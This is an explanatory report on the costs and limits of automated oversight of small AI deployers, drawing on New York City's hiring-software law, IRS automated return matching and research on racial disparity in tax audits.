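# Automated oversight of small AI deployers

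## What it costs to monitor many small AI deployers

Automated oversight of small AI deployers means using software to check whether the many small firms that build or run AI products follow the law. The argument for it is that a regulator can assign staff to each of the few companies that make the best-known AI models, but not to each of the thousands of small businesses that sell products built on those models. Tax offices, welfare agencies and financial supervisors faced the same problem earlier and have long used software to handle it.

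Take a firm of five people that sells a hiring chatbot. Employers put the chatbot on their websites, where it questions applicants and scores their answers. The firm did not train the language model behind it. It pays a larger company, the model provider, for access through an API, the interface over which the firm's software sends each request to the provider's model and receives an answer. A developer is a person or firm that builds or substantially modifies an AI model or system; a deployer uses an AI system in its work or offers it to others. The five-person firm is both, and the employers who use its chatbot are deployers too. "Small deployers", or the long tail, is shorthand for all the developers and deployers too small to attract a regulator's individual attention. (The European Union's AI Act has its own labels. It would call the five-person firm the "provider" of the hiring system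 and keep "deployer" for the employers.)

The AI Act applies to the firm even though it is small. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), which criticizes the Act, notes that it sorts systems by risk and treats employment as one of the high-risk areas, which have the strictest compliance requirements. A modest product from a tiny company can therefore be subject to some of the Act's strictest requirements.

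### Finding, checking, reviewing, remedying

An authority that wants to oversee this firm has to pay to find it, check its product, review the findings, and secure a remedy if something is wrong.

Monitoring small deployers starts with finding them, because nobody has a complete list. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) starts from 1.65 million EU enterprises with ten or more employees, of which 13.5%, or about 222,750, use AI. It assumes that a third of those also develop AI and that a tenth of the developers make something high-risk, which leaves at most 7,425 companies with a high-risk system to register in the EU's database. That count excludes the hiring firm, which has five employees. The same document puts microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, at 94% of the EU's 26.1 million small and medium-sized businesses, or about 24.5 million firms.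 If only one in a thousand of these sold a high-risk AI product, there would be about three times as many such sellers as the 7,425 companies in the official estimate.

Requiring firms to register is a cheap way to identify them. The European Commission estimates that registration takes each company two and a half hours, or €100. Only firms that know about the duty and obey it will register, but even a partial list saves an authority a good deal of searching. The Commission nonetheless proposed in November 2025 to drop registration for systems that fall in a high-risk area but qualify for an exemption. The estimated saving was at most €148,500 a year across the Union, which seems too small to justify losing track of up to 1,485 companies.

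Checking costs more. For the hiring chatbot, it would mean reading the technical documents, running invented applicants through the product and comparing their scores, and looking at what the firm does with the results. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with AI law, cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per AI system. The €7,500 matches the top of the €3,000 to €7,500 range for verification in a cost table attached to the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. These are forecasts from 2021, before the Act had its final text. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for a common Canadian compliance framework, reports a higher count of 192 to 256 person-hours per system for organisations that answer to four jurisdictions on average, or roughly 50 to 60 hours per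 jurisdiction. That count covers only fifteen organisations, ten of them public bodies, and measures their own work rather than an inspector's.

Checks also go out of date. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems now change so often that a product has probably changed by the time a human assessor finishes checking it. The hiring chatbot could change without its makers touching it if the model provider updates the underlying model.

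Review means deciding whether a violation occurred after a check has raised a suspicion. Somebody has to read the firm's explanation and judge, for instance, whether a gap in scores between two groups of applicants has a lawful reason. The Commission's staff paper puts the cost of a supervisor at about €30 an hour, or €60,000 a year. It projects that 50 enforcement staff at the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, will cover at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more inside large online platforms, or about seven systems per official. Those are big, complicated products, so a hiring chatbot should take less staff time, but not close to a hundred times less.

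A regulator that finds a violation may order the firm to fix the product, fine it, or both. It then checks whether the firm complied, and may have to defend its decision in court. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, count enforcement actions and adjudication among the costs of regulation to government, but don't estimate the cost per case. Their companion LawAI article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, adds that many agencies lack the resources to hold non-compliant firms to account, and that firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data. Fines from small firms cover little of the cost of enforcement. The AI Act's highest fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover, which for a company with sales of €600,000 is €42,000, or about eight months of one supervisor's pay. The maximum is lower for less serious violations.

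### Why size matters so little to the cost and so much to the firm

An authority must repeat much of this spending for each firm, whatever the firm's size. A hiring chatbot takes about as long to test whether the firm using it has five employees or five thousand. The authority must also give every suspected firm notice, a chance to reply and a decision with reasons. Decisions against large companies cost more because those companies can afford to contest them, but each case protects far more applicants. An authority with a fixed budget will usually achieve more with one large case than with ten small ones, so it can have sensible reasons to neglect the many small deployers.

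The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and correction. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Marino and Lane repeat a widely used figure of €400,000, which CEPS says probably began when a think tank added a year's maintenance to the top of the set-up range. Only a company that has no such system pays the full amount, and each later product costs less, so the cost per product falls as a firm grows. The five-person firm should pay much less, because the Act lets microenterprises run a simplified version. It would still have to document its AI system and provide information about it, which the Commission's original assessment estimated would cost about €8,000 per high-risk system.

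Even smaller compliance costs can strain a startup. In the podcast discussion *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier puts the outside legal cost of updating a privacy policy at around $5,000, or about 9% of the average startup's monthly spending of about $55,000. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that large firms have compliance teams to absorb such work, while small ones must pay consultants or build the skill from scratch. Some compliance software is also expensive. *PASTA* (2026), which surveys commercial compliance tools, lists one platform at $170,000 a year, about three months of that startup's entire spending.

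Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence about the costs of an earlier set of uniform duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the economic studies and finds modest overall effects. In one study, production costs rose by between 0.1% and 0.6%. The finding it calls robust is that the cost fell on small firms, while large firms gained from the market concentration that followed.

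Frazier says a startup that cannot afford a lawyer may simply ignore a new law. The regulator then has one more violator to find. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, for example with thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, but these thresholds can also exempt products that may be harmful, such as companion chatbots, because they need little computing power.

### Three kinds of automation

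Software can enter this process in three places, and the differences between them matter more than the word "automated" suggests.

An automated audit checks a product's behaviour or documents against a rule. In the hiring case, a program could submit thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. Marino and Lane describe a general version, the "Inspector", which takes in information about an AI system and returns either a finding of compliance or a list of specific defects. It would need complete, current and verifiable information, which they concede is hard to assemble. According to *PASTA*, commercial tools get their information mainly from questionnaires that the firm fills in or from scans of its code and technical workflows. Questionnaires depend on honest answers, while scans need access that a firm may give to its own contractor more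 readily than to a regulator. Automated audits make checking cheaper, but they don't find firms that nobody knew about.

Monitoring through an intermediary can help find deployers. The model provider already handles every request from the hiring chatbot and from its other customers, so it could search that traffic for signs of forbidden uses without first needing a list of firms. Tax authorities have long used a similar method, third-party reporting, which requires employers and banks to report what they pay to others. But the provider can't monitor the hiring company if it switches to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and runs it on its own machines.

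In automated enforcement, the software that flags a case also issues the penalty, stops the payment or closes the account, without an official considering the case first. This saves on review and remedy, the steps where the other two methods save least. It also removes the person who might have noticed a mistake, so the method's safety depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

### What a 95% accurate tool does to 100,000 firms

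Audits and monitoring systems produce flags, automated signals that a party may have broken a rule. A tool's false positive rate is the share of compliant parties it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of violators it fails to flag. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on both the tool and how common violations are, and people tend to misjudge it.

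Suppose an authority oversees 100,000 deployers, and 2,000 of them break a certain rule. A tool catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Comply | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,800 flags, 4,900 (72%) are wrong, so precision is 28%. Most flags are wrong because compliant firms outnumber violators by 49 to 1. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of compliant firms, but that is still more firms than the 95% of violators it catches. If 20,000 firms broke the rule instead of 2,000, the same tool would be wrong in only 17% of its flags.

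The saving is still large. At ten hours a check, examining every firm takes 1,000,000 hours, or 500 supervisors working for a year. Examining only the flagged firms takes 68,000 hours, or 34 supervisors. At the Commission's €30 an hour, the cost drops from €30 million to about €2 million. Ten hours is low compared with the two and a half days cited above, but a longer check raises both totals in proportion. The tool also misses 100 violators, and nobody will look at them again unless the authority examines some unflagged firms at random. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of automation because it leaves out the tool's running costs and assumes that somebody has already found all 100,000 firms. It also assumes that officials never make mistakes.

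A more accurate tool would help, but for small deployers it would also have to be very cheap per firm. O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a law that would take effect only once an automated test exists with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, at no more than $10,000 per evaluation. Error rates of 1% would cut the wrong flags in the example to 980 and the missed violators to 20, though a third of all flags would still be wrong. They had in mind models that cost more than $10 million to train, for which $10,000 is a minor expense. Evaluating 100,000 small deployers at that price would cost $1 billion, or $10,000 per firm, compared with €300 for ten hours of a supervisor's time.

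Which error is worse depends partly on who runs the tool. Marino and Lane, who write mainly about systems that correct themselves, worry more about passing a violator, which may lead to penalties and harm, than about making an unnecessary repair. (They call a wrongly passed violator a "false positive", the reverse of the usage above, because their Inspector tests for compliance.) That preference is acceptable for a firm that checks its own product, because the firm makes the unnecessary repairs itself. When an authority runs the tool, other people bear the burden of wrong flags. If each of the 4,900 compliant firms spent $5,000 on a lawyer to answer its flag, Frazier's figure for a privacy policy, they would spend $24.5 million in total, roughly ten times the authority's own bill for review. If the authority let the software impose penalties directly, it would also save the 68,000 hours of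 review, but it would punish 4,900 compliant firms along with 1,900 violators.

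## New York City's hiring-software law: enforcement by complaint

New York City began enforcing a law on hiring software in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It would cover many employers that use a product like the hiring chatbot. Covered employers must hire an auditor at their own expense, and the city relies mostly on complaints from job applicants to find violators.

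### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates the "automated employment decision tool". This is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law has no exemption for small employers and places no duties on the firm that made the tool.

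The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the group's impact ratio. In one example from the city's final rule, 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women scored above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can still comply with it as long as the employer publishes the number.

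Employers that use the same tool can share an audit if each gives the auditor its own data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data. A small firm like the five-person company could arrange one audit of its chatbot for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to pay for their own.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but note that the law is unclear on whether to count violations per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

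### Why so few people complained

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that skipped the audit, failed to post the summary or gave no notice. But applicants can complain only about tools they know about, and most would learn of a tool from the notice. An employer that ignores all its duties is therefore less likely to draw a complaint than one that gives notice but makes a mistake in its audit.

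Complaints work better for the agency's older laws. A worker whose boss refuses to pay for a sick day knows it at once. According to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*, workers filed 525 complaints about time off in 2025 and 264 about work schedules. The metrics have no separate line for hiring software. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144. She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to compensate.

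The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 judged it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaint line. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

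A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't get through. DCWP nonetheless replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to study why it received so few complaints.

The agency had also checked the bias audits of 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each. It took the companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had published, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the independence of the auditors, and how companies posted the results. No tribunal had ruled on these potential violations.

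That failure happened during review. DLA Piper reports that DCWP's staff did not use the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office. The cost of finding firms had little to do with it, since the names were already on a list and the audits were online. The exercise also provided no information about employers that had published no audits, because all 32 companies had published them.

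DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

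Sources disagree about whether the agency had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the agency rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first.

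WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the agency has a larger budget and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm tells companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes Levine's AI strategy as emphasizing enforcement of existing laws. Investigators will still have to divide their time between hiring software and personalized pricing, junk fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25*, passed in 2026, requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

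### What a missing audit can mean

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it drew mainly on employers that hire Cornell graduates. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the count.

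These numbers are three years old and may be out of date. The more lasting result is that the researchers could not say that any of the 373 employers with no audit had broken the law, because they could not tell whether the law applied to them. They call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for finding no audit. The right-hand column applies the law to each.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer complying? |
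|---|---|
| It uses no covered tool | Yes |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | No |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | No |
| It sends its notices by e-mail or post | Yes as to the notice, but the audit summary must be online |
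| It posted the documents where few people would look | Doubtful, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Much of the uncertainty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. Under the final rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same hiring chatbot. The law applies to the first because it rejects every applicant who scores below 60, but not to the second, which gives the score the same weight as an interview and a work sample. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider cannot see how much weight the employer gives the score.

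The researchers e-mailed the sampled employers with help from Consumer Reports, a consumer organization. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market score below that. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination suit, while not publishing risked a first penalty of at most $500 from an agency that mostly waited for complaints. Wright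 and colleagues say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which looked for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had audits that the search could find. The paper also cites an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures can't be used to measure lawbreaking either, because a lot of tracking software may fall outside the law's definition.

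Even published audits can make a tool look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no results suggesting a violation of the four-fifths rule. But many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and the tools could often fall below the rule's threshold once the researchers accounted for these applicants.

### What a web crawler could find

A web crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds, could do much of this searching for very little money. The students in the 2023 study, who had four employers each, spent up to 310 hours in total on one snapshot of 391 employers. Each week, a crawler could visit the website of every employer advertising a job in the city, and a language model could sort the pages it copied.

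Software could also check the audits it found: it could flag missing groups and audits more than a year old, and recalculate the ratios. It could probably have caught some of the faults in the 32 companies' audits, but judging whether an auditor is independent takes information about contracts and finances that the audit may not contain. Saving a copy of each page would also help. Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results, and they had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had saved it.

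The crawler would make mistakes. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were. The students were told to record anything plausible, so a careful classifier should do better, but privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits look similar to the audit reports. The published audits came as reports, slides and web pages, and Gerchick and colleagues had to copy some tables by hand. A crawler would also miss any notice that an employer sent by e-mail or post.

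Better software would fix some of these problems, but it would not resolve null compliance. Suppose a crawler visits 10,000 employers and flags 9,500 because it finds no audit, about the same proportion as in the 2023 study. If 1,000 of those employers are breaking the law, 11% of the flags are correct, but if 5,000 are, the share rises to 53%. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, and crawling the same websites again won't help. An official would have to ask each flagged employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives the results. At one hour per employer, that would take nearly five officials working full-time for a year, and most employers would probably answer, as those in the survey did, that the law doesn't apply to them. Checking whether they are right would take much longer.

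The agency could narrow the search with a crawler, which can detect the chatbot's code if it appears on an employer's careers page. This would at least separate employers that have the tool from those that may not. The agency could also pick 200 silent employers at random and investigate them properly. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. At ten hours per employer, the investigations would occupy one official for a year. If 20 of the 200 turned out to be violating the law, the agency could estimate that between 6% and 15% of all silent employers were, and decide whether a larger effort was worth the money.

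Automating only the checks on published audits could make matters worse. The agency would find faults mainly among employers that had published audits, which would give other employers one more reason not to publish.

The city could make an employer's silence more informative by changing the law to require every employer that advertises a job to state whether it uses hiring software and how it weighs the output. An employer hiding a covered tool would then have to make a false statement. A state bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. It was awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The city could also have vendors name their customers, although Wright and colleagues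 point out that it has no regulatory power over vendors based elsewhere. A list of the chatbot's customers would show officials which employers had bought it, but they would still have to ask each one how it used the scores.

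## Tax authorities: matching returns against third-party reports

New York City's officials could not tell whether an employer with no published audit was breaking the law. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can check wages more easily, because third-party reporting gives it the employer's figure to compare with the worker's tax return. Software can make that comparison for far more returns than the IRS's staff could read.

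A nurse might earn $70,000 at a private clinic, $800 in bank interest and $6,000 in cash for repairing her neighbours' bicycles. She owes tax on all of it. The clinic and the bank must report what they paid her, but the neighbours report nothing.

### From the employer's report to the Tax Court

The clinic and the bank each send one copy of their report to the nurse and another to the government. The IRS calls these reports information returns. It received 4.47 billion of them in the year to September 2025, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026), and fewer than a million came on paper.

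The IRS's Automated Underreporter Program compares these reports with people's tax returns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Information Returns* (2020) that most people file in April, but the matching starts in late August or early September and runs again in January and April. The IRS waits so that it doesn't flag people just because someone else's report hasn't arrived.

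The program used 27 of the 50 kinds of information return that GAO counted. The IRS prefers forms whose figures correspond to a particular line of the tax return, and it skips those too rare to justify the programming. To check the nurse's interest, the software only has to compare the bank's $800 with the amount she entered, which requires no prediction.

Even this simple check produces more flags than the IRS can handle. For tax year 2018, the program found 22.3 million cases with discrepancies and selected 2.9 million, or 13%, for an examiner to review. The IRS favours cases where the extra tax is large and likely to be collectable, but also tries to cover every type of taxpayer. In 2013, the program closed about 2,400 cases per full-time post. At that pace, closing all 22.3 million in a year would take about 9,200 posts, and the program had 1,428 in 2025.

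An examiner then reads the selected return and tries to explain the discrepancy, such as the nurse having entered her interest on the wrong line, without contacting anyone. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reported in *Automated Underreporter Program Tax Assessments Have Increased Significantly* (2015) that the share of selected cases examiners cleared this way fell from 34% in 2004 to 14% in 2013. TIGTA attributes the drop to studies that the IRS used to improve its rules for selecting cases.

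If the examiner can't explain the discrepancy, the IRS sends a CP2000 notice, which proposes a change to the tax bill. When the extra tax is $10,000 or more, or the taxpayer is due a refund, the IRS first asks for an explanation in a preliminary notice. The nurse can agree to the change or send documents showing that her return was right, in which case the examiner closes the case with no change. If she can't support her figures, she can appeal within the IRS. After that the IRS issues a formal notice of deficiency, which she can contest in the US Tax Court.

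In the 2025 fiscal year the program closed 987,460 cases in which it had sent a notice, about twice the number of audits the IRS closed. It assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax and interest, or roughly $6,000 per case and $4.1 million per post. TIGTA counted 4.9 million cases and 2,014 posts for 2013, but that case count may include cases that never led to a notice.

The IRS's annual table doesn't show how many of the 987,460 cases ended with no change, so the program's precision can't be calculated from it. A 2008 TIGTA audit, *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct*, reached the conclusion in its title, but also found that managers did not consistently deal with errors found in quality reviews. The 14% figure from 2013 covers only wrong flags that examiners caught before writing to taxpayers.

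Some errors come from the reports themselves. If someone uses the nurse's Social Security number to get a job, the employer will report wages under her name. TIGTA notes that victims may first learn of the identity theft from an underreporter notice. The software has compared the figures correctly, but the nurse must explain income she never had. Banks and brokers can also correct a report after the taxpayer has filed. Matching is most reliable when both figures measure the same thing over the same period. Australia's welfare agency ignored this condition when it averaged people's annual income.

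Third-party reports also help with people who file nothing. If the nurse sends no return, the clinic's report still shows that she earned $70,000, so the IRS can infer much more from her silence than New York City can from an employer's. A related program, the Automated Substitute for Return Program, uses such reports to construct a return for her. In 2025 it assessed $2.9 billion with 106 posts, nearly seven times as much per post as the underreporter program.

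The IRS may never collect much of that money. The substitute return counts reported income but leaves out the credits she could have claimed, and GAO found that it relies on forms that report income rather than deductions, so the bill is often too high. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, criticized the program for assessing tax on many people who had never replied and collecting little of what it assessed. *IRS Reliance on Automated Enforcement Assessments Has Declined Significantly But Concerns Remain* traces similar complaints to 1991. TIGTA (2026) found that in a recent drive against people who hadn't filed, the IRS also sent first notices to 4,748 taxpayers who had filed, which delayed the processing of their returns.

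### How much people evade when nobody else reports

Ordinary audits can't show how common evasion is, because tax authorities choose people who look suspicious. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* by studying a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

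The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat* puts the evasion rate in Denmark at 0.3% for income that a third party reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of income. If the rates apply to those shares, taxpayers evaded tax on about 2% of their income, and nearly nine-tenths of the evasion came from the 5% that only they reported. The true rate for self-reported income could be higher, since even a thorough auditor may miss cash income.

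NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the study, attributes Denmark's low overall tax evasion more to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, than to unusual honesty among Danes. The 37% evasion rate where cheating is easy supports that explanation.

American figures show a similar pattern. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the budget research group CRFB, cites the IRS's estimate that people misreported only 1% of income such as wages between 2014 and 2016. Where there is little or no third-party reporting, people misreport their income about half the time, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*. The IRS projects these rates forward to make its estimates for later years. On that basis, CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that individuals underreported $381 billion in tax, including $179 billion on income with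 little or no third-party reporting. Non-farm sole proprietors, who run businesses in their own names, account for $117 billion.

Reporting doesn't explain the whole difference. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so employees have less opportunity to evade it. The IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting and higher still with withholding. Business income is also harder to calculate than a salary, and some people may choose cash work because the income is easy to hide.

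GAO reports mixed results from a 2017 study by Joel Slemrod and colleagues. When American payment companies had to start reporting the card payments that businesses received, some business owners declared higher receipts. But many of them also declared higher expenses, which no third party reports, and this offset part of the increase in their taxable income. Owners may respond to reporting on one part of a business by moving the evasion to another part.

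### Why a report deters more than a better algorithm

Suppose hiding the bicycle money saves the nurse $1,000 in tax. If the IRS finds out, she must pay the $1,000 and a $200 penalty. If she cares only about money, she will hide the income unless the chance of discovery is above 83%, because $1,000 is 83% of $1,200.

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in 2025, and individuals filed 162.8 million returns that year. Even if every audit had been of an individual, the average chance of being audited would have been about 0.3%. Suppose 10 million people hide income and a new algorithm directs every audit at one of them. Choosing audits better doesn't let the IRS do more of them, so each evader's chance of an audit would still be only about 5%, and hiding the money would still pay on average.

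An algorithm also needs relevant data. The nurse's return looks the same whether she left out $6,000 she earned repairing bicycles or never repaired any. Software might detect that she spends more than she appears to earn, but only if somebody reports her spending. The bank's report, by contrast, gives the IRS the amount of her interest and identifies a third party who can confirm it.

The bank also sends the nurse a copy, so she knows what the IRS knows. This probably matters a great deal, because the IRS pursues only about 13% of the discrepancies it finds, far below 83%. The chance of pursuit must be much higher for large omissions, which the IRS favours when it selects cases, and taxpayers don't know how large an omission has to be for the IRS to pursue it. Many people may also copy the figures from the form without thinking about cheating.

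The reliability of a third-party report depends largely on who makes it. A clinic that employs a nurse deducts her wages from its taxable profit, so it has a reason to report them in full. Neighbours who pay her for work gain nothing by reporting it, and might get a lower price for keeping quiet. A model provider required to report on its own paying customers would have some of the same incentives as the neighbours.

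Better detection still has value. The IRS's Return Review Program screens returns before refunds go out, and IRS officials told GAO that it had stopped $10.98 billion in confirmed fraud between January 2015 and September 2019, a return of about 1,800% on its cost. The program uses several analytic techniques to find suspicious returns, but it also checks returns against employers' reports, so its results aren't due to algorithms alone. People also respond to the risk of an audit when the authority can make that risk large and credible. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit affected self-reported income, and that the effect grew with the probability of an audit stated in the letter.

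Reports are also of limited use if nobody follows up on them. Accounting Today's *IRS overlooks billions in potential taxes from nonfilers* describes a TIGTA audit of the reports that payment companies file. The IRS identified 325,060 businesses that filed no return despite a combined $203 billion in reported payments, but it did not work on their cases, partly because it lacked money and staff. Those payments are gross receipts, so the tax owed would be far smaller.

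### Racial disparity in audit selection

The IRS would probably discover the bicycle money only in an audit, and it uses software to help choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied whether the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers at equal rates. The IRS doesn't ask people their race, so the researchers estimated it statistically. Because these estimates contain errors, they calculated a range for the disparity instead of a single number. The Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds* reports that they had access to 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014.

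One study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, gives the gap as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. These figures imply that the IRS audited between 1.2% and 1.6% of Black taxpayers and between 0.3% and 0.4% of everyone else.

A large part of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the income of low-paid workers. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays claimants any part of it that exceeds the tax they owe. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

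Elzayn and colleagues attribute this largely to a policy decision to prioritize finding overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. A hypothetical pair of EITC claimants shows how that choice affects which returns are selected.

| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected error | Child may not qualify as a dependant | Business income may be too low |
| Chance of an error | 80% | 40% |
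| Tax at stake | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| Expected tax found | $1,200 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $150 | $1,000 |
| Expected tax per dollar spent | $8 | $4 |

Software will select A if it ranks returns by the chance of an improper credit, and B if it ranks them by total underreported tax. A is also cheaper to audit, because the IRS can ask A by post for proof that the child qualifies, while an examiner has to go through B's accounts. An agency short of money may prefer A even though auditing B would find more than three times as much tax.

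Elzayn and colleagues used the real data to test selecting EITC claimants for audit by total underreported tax, while keeping the number of claimants audited the same. They found that this would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and detect more noncompliance. The audits would deal more often with business income and less often with dependants, and each would cost more. The software had produced the disparity without data on anyone's race, and removing the disparity would not require such data either.

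The IRS accepted much of the criticism. Daniel Werfel, then its commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. In September 2023 he said the agency would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the EITC and certain other refundable credits.

Later audit figures are partly consistent with that promise. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarizes a TIGTA report, shows that in 2024 the IRS started more audits of people with incomes above $400,000 and fewer of everyone else. In 2025 it started fewer of both. The additional tax it proposed after audits by mail still rose that year, from $6 billion to $7.7 billion, while the amount from field audits, in which examiners meet taxpayers, kept falling. These figures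 don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

### AI at an agency with fewer staff

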